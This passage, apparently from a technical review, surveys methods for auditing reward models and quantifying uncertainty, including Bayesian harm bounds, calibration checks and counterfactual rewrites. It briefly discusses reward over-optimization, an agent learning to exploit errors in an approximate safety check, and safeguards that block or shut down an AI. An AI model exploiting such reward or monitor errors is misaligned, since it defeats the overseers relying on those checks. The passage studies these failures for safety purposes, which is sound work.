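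Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If h is any quantity that varies from answer to answer, adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the judges are right or all wrong by h. The auditor needs an outside measure of quality, and any noise in that measure looks just like an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of −0.21 with each other.

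Ensembles still helped somewhat. When judges chose among up to 32 attempts at school maths problems, a panel of five picked a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably beat the plain mean. But the test was small and used a model that solved only 3% of the problems.

Some of those elaborate rules mark an answer down when the judges disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ones are all versions of a single formula, which replaces the reward r with

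r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E averages over the ensemble, and β is the weight on the KL penalty from the training objective. The result approaches the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose four members give an off-topic answer a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2, but the formula gives 1.5 with β = 5 and −0.4 with β = 1. If all five members give 3, the result is 3 whatever β is, so the formula can't correct a mistake that every member shares. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that when an ensemble shares a bias, training converges to the policy that is best according to the biased average.

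The algebra is not specific to text, so it should apply equally to an ensemble of world models trained on the same recordings. But all of these experiments used reward models.

### A posterior over a few weights

Training five networks takes about five times as much compute as training one. It takes less compute to keep one trained network and estimate how far its weights could move before it fitted the data noticeably worse. The Laplace approximation does this by treating the trained weights as the peak of a posterior and measuring how sharply the posterior curves there. It then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution of matching width.

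A language model has too many weights for a full Laplace approximation, so researchers restrict the calculation to low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA fine-tuning leaves each large weight matrix fixed and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the combination, called Laplace-LoRA, for adapters with about six million weights. An auditor can apply it after ordinary fine-tuning, without changing the trained network.

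*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, gives the covariance of the adapter weights as Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where F is the curvature that comes from the data and λ sets how tightly the prior keeps the weights near zero. It gives the output for a new input as approximately normal, with the trained network's output as the mean and JΣJᵀ as the variance, where J is the rate at which the output changes with each adapter weight. For a reward model, this variance provides an error bar for every score.

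*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied the method to reward models. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the error bars reduced over-optimization when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers. The network in the 2026 paper instead treats the reward as an unknown quantity and computes a posterior for it from a few demonstrations supplied at the time of use.

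Laplace-LoRA has three weaknesses. Where the data don't constrain some combination of weights, F is close to zero and the variance is about 1/λ, so the error bar depends on the value someone chose for λ. The normal distribution also covers only the neighbourhood of one solution. Finally, the pretrained weights stay fixed, so every draw from the posterior has the same pretraining. Shared pretraining also made the less diverse ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues weaker. An error from pretraining will probably appear in every draw, with a small error bar.

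### A model's own continuations

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt. This doesn't change its weights, so what it infers from the examples shows only in its next prediction. Under one condition, predictions alone are enough to recover a posterior.

The editor who found ten errors in 20 answers had a beta posterior for the error rate, with parameters 11 and 11, so the next answer has a 0.5 chance of containing an error. The editor can draw an imaginary answer with that probability, add it to the data, update, and draw another. After an imaginary error the chance becomes 12/23, and after an imaginary correct answer it becomes 11/23. Over thousands of imaginary answers the error rate settles, perhaps at 0.43 in one run and 0.58 in the next. Across many runs, these final values follow exactly the original beta distribution. This procedure, called predictive resampling,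 never uses the posterior directly.

It works because imaginary data contain no information. Averaged over everything the editor might imagine next, the forecast has to stay where it was, and it does: half of 12/23 plus half of 11/23 is 0.5. In general,

E[p(x | data, X)] = p(x | data)

where X is an example drawn from the model's own prediction. A series of forecasts with this property is a martingale. Every Bayesian model of data whose order doesn't matter satisfies the condition, but nothing forces a language model to. If an imaginary error raised its forecast to 0.7 and an imaginary correct answer lowered it only to 0.4, the average would be 0.55. The forecast would drift upwards without any new evidence, and the final values would not be draws from a posterior. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested for this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) and reported that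 language models do violate the condition.

Jesson and colleagues assume that the condition holds at least approximately and use predictive resampling to compute a "generative predictive p-value". In each run, the real and imaginary examples together replace one draw of θ, and the model generates a replicated dataset from them. The test quantity is the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a dataset, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The p-value then works as in a holdout check, so it is low when the model gives the real data a lower probability than the replicated data.

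The researchers used a low p-value to predict that a model could not do a task. Llama-2 7B could label film reviews and was good at sorting news by topic, but it could not match medical questions and was barely better than chance at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With 20 runs of ten imaginary examples each, the p-value separated the two kinds of task better than chance at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. A version without imaginary examples, which takes less compute, raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the tasks the model couldn't do.

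Ten imaginary examples are far from the infinite number in the theorem. On synthetic tables of numbers, where Jesson and colleagues could compute the exact Bayesian answer, the p-values moved towards it as they raised the number of imaginary examples from two to 100. They have no exact answer to compare against for language, and they leave measuring the error to future work. The p-value can still be a useful predictor of failure for a model that violates the martingale condition, since the experiments directly measured how well it predicts failure. But for such a model, a threshold of 0.05 has no fixed meaning, and an auditor would have to calibrate it on tasks with known answers.

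Nobody seems to have tried this on a world model that takes actions as input. The states within a rollout come in a fixed order, so each example would have to be a whole episode, and the model would have to accept earlier episodes as input. The ANYmal simulator cannot accept them because it receives only the last 32 states.

### A posterior over rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, so the Bayesian version returns a distribution over rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bayesian version to audit a language model's objective.

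The researchers first gave several models a known objective by training each one against a classifier that detects toxic text, until it seldom produced any. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original and treated the trained model's as preferred. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θᵀφ(o), where φ(o) is a frozen language model's internal representation of the completion o. With a normal prior on the weights θ and the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood, this is Bayesian logistic regression. They approximated the posterior by an independent normal distribution for each weight. This gives the auditor an explicit prior and posterior, but requires assuming a much simpler reward than a full network could represent.

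Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the weights' log variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −897 after five rounds and −196 with a single round. Accuracy hardly differed, at 75.2% and 76.0% of pairs.

The paper presents this as strong evidence that the rounds reduce ambiguity, but the narrowing is smaller than the total suggests. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If θ has one weight for each, the drop of 701 comes to 0.34 per weight, so a typical standard deviation shrank by about 16%. The posterior's total volume shrank by a factor of around 10¹⁵² only because small reductions multiply over 2,048 dimensions. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in five batches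 or in one, so any extra narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation, not from the rounds themselves.

The diagnostics separate two kinds of uncertainty about a preference. One would remain even if θ were known, because the choice is close. The other comes from disagreement among the rewards in the posterior, and the researchers measure it by the mutual information between θ and the preference. To test whether the posterior can expose inputs on which the inferred reward is unreliable, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected completions. The variance of the reward ranked an affected completion above an unaffected one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 63% to 71% for the posterior mean. The toxicity classifier's own score did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the spread of a posterior contains information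 missing from its mean.

Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a completion's distance from the training data. This is weaker evidence. With independent weights, the variance is Σσᵢ²φᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th weight and φᵢ is the i-th feature. Because the researchers standardized the features, this sum is itself a squared distance from the centre of the training data, so the two quantities would rise together even if the reward were perfectly accurate far from the data.

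Finally, the researchers trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the posterior mean from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing incoherent fragments. With the means from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the classifier. This was a fairly easy case because one classifier defined the whole objective and the researchers had examples from before and after training. On a second task, helpfulness, the inferred reward predicted about 73% of pairs correctly.

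### A bound on the chance of harm

Yoshua Bengio's talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* describes a robot choosing between two doors. Two theories fit its data equally well. In one, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. In the other, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. If the robot settles on the second theory, it goes left and may kill someone, but if it considers both, it goes right, because neither theory predicts harm there.

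Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this idea into a bound. A theory τ is a complete probabilistic world model, and h(τ) is the probability of harm that it gives for a proposed action. The true theory is τ*. Given data D, let τ̃ be the theory that maximizes P(τ | D) × h(τ), so it is both plausible and pessimistic. If the observations are independent draws from τ*, then after enough of them

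h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃)

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. Since τ̃ has the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true theory's. An auditor can thus block any action for which h(τ̃) exceeds a chosen limit, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't assume independent observations. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest h among the kept theories is at least the true theory's h at every time and for every action.

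A strong guarantee makes the safeguard very cautious. In the experiment, an agent chose among ten options whose average rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and an explosion killed the agent and ended the episode if a reward was too high. There are 1,024 such lists, all equally likely beforehand, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while an α close to one let most actions through and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the safeguard did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over the posterior.

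Both bounds assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, more data will move the posterior towards the candidates closest to reality overall, which may be badly wrong about the action in question. With enough short putts, for example, the posterior over the first golf model's single parameter would become very narrow, even though no value of that parameter accounts for putting speed, and a bound computed from that posterior would look as rigorous as a valid one.

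The bounds also require someone to define harm and calculate the posterior, and so far the posterior can be calculated only in toy problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate it. They acknowledge that an agent might then learn to exploit the approximation's errors, a problem that reward models also have.

Their work belongs to "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a world model, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's actions against both. Critics object that nearly all the difficulty lies in building a world model that predicts well enough. To decide whether a piece of code is safe to run, for example, the model has to detect a previously unknown security hole. If it can't, caution doesn't help, because the verifier would have to block all code. They also doubt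 that a posterior improves much on an ensemble, since a posterior over neural networks would include many networks that had learned the same spurious pattern.

Defenders reply that the world model needs to predict only what matters for the specification. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Learning the rules of chess is much easier than playing well, so a simple model of the rules could be enough to verify that a far stronger player won't lose within a set number of moves. The critics answer that the variables relevant to safety can depend on almost anything. The two sides are closer on Bayesian methods, since one defender accepts that a method whose prior is just a neural network's would behave much like a large ensemble.

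The chess example works because chess has a short, complete list of rules. A specification such as "never tamper with this sensor" may be close enough to that, but "do no harm" is not. For cases in between, the defenders suggest comparing the world model's predictions with events as they happen and shutting the AI down at the first contradiction. This would be a continuous predictive check, but it would come too late if the first contradiction were the harm itself.

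## Comparing a reward model's simulated preferences with human ones

To run a predictive check on a reward model, an auditor needs pairs of answers that people have judged and that the developer kept out of training. The auditor simulates one choice per pair using the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), then computes a test quantity from the full set of simulated choices. After repeating this many times, the auditor compares the simulated values with the value computed from the human choices. If an ensemble of reward models is available, each simulation can use a different member.

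Researchers have tried many parts of this check, but the complete version is still only a proposal. The meaning of a failure depends on the test quantity. Better reward scores can fix poor calibration or an exaggerated preference for long answers. However, the Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) or consistent differences in taste between raters, whatever scores it uses.

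### Agreement at each score gap

The most direct check groups pairs of answers by the gap between their scores and compares predicted with actual human agreement in each group. In an invented example, 400 held-out pairs have a gap of two points. The formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer in 88% of them, or about 352 pairs, with a standard error of 6.5 pairs. If people prefer it in only 284 pairs (71%), the shortfall is about ten standard errors. The standard error assumes independent judgments, so it would be too small if a few raters had supplied them all, but those raters' habits would have to be very strong to explain a shortfall this large.

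Agreement of 71% corresponds to a gap of 0.9 points, so these scores are more than twice as far apart as they should be. If the same holds at every gap, dividing all the scores by 2.2 fixes the problem. Without this correction, the KL penalty in training is effectively less than half as strong as the developer intended, because the optimal policy depends on r/β.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers plotted how often people agreed with a reward model's preference between two answers against the gap between the answers' scores. Reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness followed the predicted curve closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with them a little more often than predicted. The researchers trusted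 the scores only within the range they had tested and for answers like those in the training data.

Even within that range, accuracy fell when both answers had high scores. Some of this drop is expected because two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, which give each answer close to a 50% chance of being chosen. Simulating choices for the same pairs would show how much of the drop the scores predict.

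A calibration curve averages over all pairs with the same reward gap, so overconfidence about one kind of answer can cancel underconfidence about another. In a separate test, the Anthropic reward model made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found very little earlier work on the calibration of reward models, and it describes an easy mistake in calculating it. If an auditor always uses the predicted probability of the answer that people chose, the predicted event happens in every pair by construction, so even a perfect reward model looks badly underconfident. Using the probability of the higher-scoring answer avoids this.

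Rescaling can also hide a fault. The reward model in *WildReward* (2026) had an average calibration error below 3%, but only after the researchers fitted a slope and an intercept to convert score gaps into probabilities. The fitted slope would cancel out a uniform stretch of the scores like the one in the invented example.

Auditors can also group answers by the language model that wrote them. *CHARM* (2025) compares each language model's win rate implied by a reward model's scores with the one implied by human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. Reward models overvalued some language models, and recalibration reduced the mismatch, even for language models that the researchers hadn't used in the recalibration.

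### How often the longer answer wins

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, but people like longer answers too. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 answers and treated it as contrary to what people want. However, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 60% of comparisons, and 66% on some kinds of prompt. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that thorough answers tend to be long, so a correlation of zero may be the wrong target.

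A reward model's preference for longer answers is hard to judge without human choices on the same pairs. *PIKA* (2025) reports that the answer a reward model scored highest of five was the longest on 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, and concludes that length was not the dominant factor. Random choice would have picked the longest answer 20% of the time. Whether 30.8% is too high depends on how often people would have picked the longest answer. A predictive check compares how often the longer answer wins in the simulated choices and in the human ones.

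On the training pairs, however, this check can be almost as uninformative as the editor's check on the error rate. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of numbers φ(a) that represent the answer. If training has fully minimized the loss, then

Σ (y − p) × (φ(a) − φ(b)) = 0

where the sum runs over the training pairs, y is 1 if the person preferred a and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability that a wins. Suppose some weighted combination of the φ values tracks length. The winning answers' average advantage in length is then the same in the simulations as in the human choices, because training has made it so. Real training stops before the minimum, so the match is only approximate. Held-out pairs of the same kind are a slightly harder test. Better still are subsets where people's taste for length should change, such as prompts that ask for a short reply.

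### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this voting paradox to show that no reward model can represent some group preferences. In this example, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% split on every pair, when the actual split is 67% to 33%.

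Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves exactly when scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities. Let ℓ(A, B) be the logarithm of the odds that A beats B. Under Bradley-Terry this is the difference between their scores, and around any loop the differences cancel:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

In the voting paradox, each term is log 2, so the sum is 2.08 and no scores fit. The condition can also fail when the majorities don't form a circle. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice the difference between B and C most easily. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet the best-fitting scores put B above A and give A only a 47% chance of beating B, an error that checking that pair would reveal.

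Circles also arise by chance. If three answers are equally good and one person judges each pair, the choices form a circle one time in four. An auditor therefore has to compare the observed number of circles with the number in simulated choices. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for language models' choices between films, using one set of simulations from coin tosses and another from fitted Bradley-Terry strengths.

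Xing ran a similar check on 15,001 human votes from Chatbot Arena, which compared 32 chatbots, after removing ties and rarely compared pairs. Xing fitted one Bradley-Terry strength per chatbot, simulated the votes 2,000 times, and measured how much of the squared log-odds was circular, meaning that no scores could represent it. The share was 4.2% in the real votes and averaged 2.5% in the simulations, with a p-value of 0.008. The Bradley-Terry formula failed the check, but only slightly. After allowing for sampling noise, the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss is worth one bit.

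The votes also come from many prompts and voters, and pooling them can by itself produce circular preferences, as it did with the three raters above. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it might fit the same votes better than a model that gives each chatbot a single strength.

Most preference datasets don't permit this check. If each answer appears in only one pair, the comparisons contain no loops, and some set of scores can match any choice probabilities. An auditor would need people to compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt, ideally with several raters per pair. If the preferences turn out to be circular, the model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) can represent them by describing each answer with a vector instead of a single score.

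### Raters with different tastes

Suppose half the raters always pick the longer answer and half always pick the shorter one. The raters split evenly on every pair, and a reward model that scores all answers equally predicts this split. But if we use that model to simulate raters who judge 40 pairs each, they will usually pick the longer answer between 14 and 26 times, whereas the real raters pick it either 40 times or never. Bradley-Terry scores don't depend on who is judging, so no choice of scores can reproduce this spread between raters.

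The check requires a record of who judged each pair. Without that record, consistent disagreement between raters looks like noise, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result showing that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater. If several people judge each pair, developers can at least model how their preferences split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models to predict the share of people who would prefer an answer, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula.

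In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity and the instructions the rater received. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks alternatives by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an alternative to another one. A well-known voting rule uses the same principle.

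Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority would benefit greatly from the information, but the reward model learns to score it low. The model can still pass a predictive check, because if 80% of users prefer the answer without the grants, it can predict 80%. The choices record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly, and the researchers prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data.

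Their method for detecting hidden context is to train a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and answer a beats answer b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

They then compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer's distribution. They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs, and 0.53 on the two combined. A version of the model with a different form of distribution gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the two aims lowered r² in both versions, so a drop is a useful warning that the data may mix aims. But no fixed threshold identifies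 mixed data in both versions, because 0.53 came from mixed data in one and from a single aim in the other.

Mixing the aims also made the reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, each with one safe and one harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%, with accuracy on helpfulness only two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

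### Judging sequences of actions

When people compare sequences of actions, such as the video clips in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model of choice usually also assumes that they prefer the sequence with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum because it leaves out the penalty for the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

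The researchers propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a sequence falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the largest total reward still achievable from a given state. The speeding car has high regret because its final state is so bad.

To compare the two assumptions, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid and collected 1,812 choices between short routes from 50 of them. The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so a poor fit would reflect the assumed rule of choice rather than badly learned rewards. Regret predicted held-out choices better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical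 probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made.

A second comparison, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, shows more clearly what summed reward misses. People still tended to prefer the route that left the vehicle better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. There would be no such correlation if preferences depended only on summed reward. Regret was also the better rule for learning rewards when data were scarce. With small samples of the human choices, assuming regret produced near-optimal driving more often than assuming summed reward, while with large samples both assumptions produced near-optimal driving.

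In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained raters to follow a preference model instead of changing the model. One group learned to calculate summed reward before judging routes, and another learned to calculate regret. Each group then followed its rule more closely than a control group did. In a new game, the summed-reward training still had an effect but the regret training did not, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

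A closer fit did not always produce a better reward function. In the original game, the choices of the group trained in summed reward fitted the assumed rule better, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. A reward model can therefore pass a predictive check because its raters have learned to follow the assumed rule, even if its reward is no closer to what they want.

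Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbot training treats a whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the rules. Their results, and those of Knox and colleagues, matter more for robots and for AI agents that people judge over many steps.

### Preferences from before the training

A reward model has no explicit prior to simulate from, and its scoring layer usually starts with random weights, so its first scores mean little. An auditor can instead examine an earlier version of the reward model, or the language model the developers built it from.

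*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an open-source reward model on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Only the later version had trained on these pairs, but both had trained on three other datasets, so the earlier one had also learned some preferences. The earlier version agreed with the human choice in 57% of pairs and the later one in 74%, though the later version got 8% of the pairs wrong that the earlier one had got right. A regression of scores on features of the answers estimated that harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the earlier version and raised it by 2.09 in the later one.

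They call the remaining 26% of disagreements "alignment resistance", but a predictive check might not show a misfit. Under a Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer. If the two scores in every pair were one point apart, for example, a perfectly calibrated reward model would disagree with 27% of the choices. An auditor would have to simulate choices from the actual score gaps to find out whether 26% is too many.

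Noisy labels probably explain part of the disagreement. When Revel and colleagues asked a separate language model to label the pairs, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. The lower agreement could also arise because the language model and the reward model share a bias.

A reward model can inherit lasting preferences from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships,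 such as "love", lower.

The researchers found the same difference between Llama and Gemma in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward modelling. They also inverted the formula for the optimal policy to calculate an implied reward. If optimizing one language model (π₁) against a reward had produced another (π₂), that reward would be proportional to log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x), plus a constant for each prompt. This log difference can be huge for unlikely words, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. For the "greatest thing" question, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes.

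Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. Across their experiments, removing most of the difference between the two took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both with that much data.

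This resembles a prior that the data have only partly overridden. Few pairs in a typical preference dataset are likely to involve a choice between love and freedom, so the base model's leanings may persist there even after training has settled more common questions. However, the experiments compare reward models only with each other, so they don't show which base model is closer to human values. They also rely mainly on one-word answers.

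### Accuracy as the only test quantity

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of cases in which the better answer gets the highest score. This amounts to a predictive check with a single test quantity that ignores how far apart the scores are. The stretched scores in the invented example would not lower accuracy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The labels mostly come from checking whether answers are correct, not from people's preferences. Scoring is based on accuracy alone, except on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On those, a reward model also earns credit if the gap between its scores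 for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for the right ones.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between subject areas. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted which response humans preferred in 71% of mathematics pairs but only 57% of coding pairs.

The benchmark predicts results well under best-of-n, where n outputs are drawn and the one that the reward model scores highest is kept. Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from one language model and used each of 113 reward models to select among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the selected answers across seven sets of tasks. The group included both weak and strong reward models, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two good ones.

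The link between benchmark scores and policy quality was much weaker under reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy because their developers had built them on a different base model from the policy's. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier reported that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to go with worse training results.

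One likely reason for the contrast is that best-of-n chooses among answers the original policy already produces, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers unlike any in the benchmark. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how strongly the policy learns from each answer.

Benchmark rankings predict results in use even less well when the aim is to satisfy individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they matched personal preferences. Its ranking correlated at only 0.26 with results under best-of-n and 0.37 under reinforcement learning, and the correlations were lower for the two other personalized benchmarks it tested. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base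 model instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

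## Changing one feature of an answer at a time

A reward model may give long answers high scores because they are long, or because long answers tend to be better in other ways. To find out which, an auditor can change one feature of an answer, such as its length, tone or layout, leave the rest alone, and measure how much the score changes. This is a conditional query, like changing one input to a regression and checking the new prediction. Researchers have published and tested several versions of this check for reward models, though they don't call it Bayesian workflow.

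A correlation between length and score doesn't show how length affects the score. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and subtracts 0.5 if the answer is long. An auditor collects 100 long answers, of which 80 are correct, and 100 short ones, of which 30 are correct. The long answers average 1.1 points and the short ones 0.6. The reward model seems to reward length by half a point, yet lengthening any one of these short answers would lower its score by half a point. A larger sample of the same kind would give the same wrong result. Comparing correct answers only with other correct answers would fix this, but that works only for features that someone recorded.

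### Rewriting twice

In a regression, each input has its own column, so it is easy to change one and leave the others alone. The features of a text aren't stored separately, so the auditor needs a second version of the answer and usually asks a language model to write it. But language models also make corrections that weren't requested. When GPT-4o rewrites a film review to change its sentiment, it nearly always corrects the spelling too, even if the instructions forbid other changes.

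Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, get around this by rewriting twice. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. If y lacks the feature, its contribution to the estimate is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

where R is the score. If y has the feature, the 0 and 1 trade places and the sign flips. The estimated effect is the average of δ over all the answers. The original answer's score never enters the formula. Both scores belong to rewritten text, so a correction that the rewriter always makes appears in both and cancels.

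One example is a review full of typos, and the feature being tested is whether it starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. The original starts with a vowel and scores −7.6. The first rewrite starts with a consonant, has no typos and scores −5.6. Comparing these two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restores the vowel, keeps the correct spelling and also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

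Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution in both directions, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature.

They tested the method on cases where the true effect was known. In one, they added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. As the errors became more frequent, the plain comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. In another, they used a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length, as the reward model and selected samples in which long reviews were increasingly positive. The plain comparison's estimate closely tracked the selection, the single rewrite's drifted a little, and the double rewrite's didn't change.

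On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The developers of one of the reward models, OffsetBias, had set out to remove length bias among other faults. The model had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalize complexity.

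The weak point is the assumption about side effects. Correcting the spelling probably satisfies it, but changing the length may not, because the rewriter has to add or remove content. If it adds a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes the example when it shortens the answer again, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of the example. Reber and colleagues concede that rewrites have no ground truth, so they judged the quality by reading them. They also leave open how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a policy trained on its scores.

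### Comparing the effect with human taste

A reward model's sensitivity to a feature is a fault only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then compared the majority votes with the choices of four reward models.

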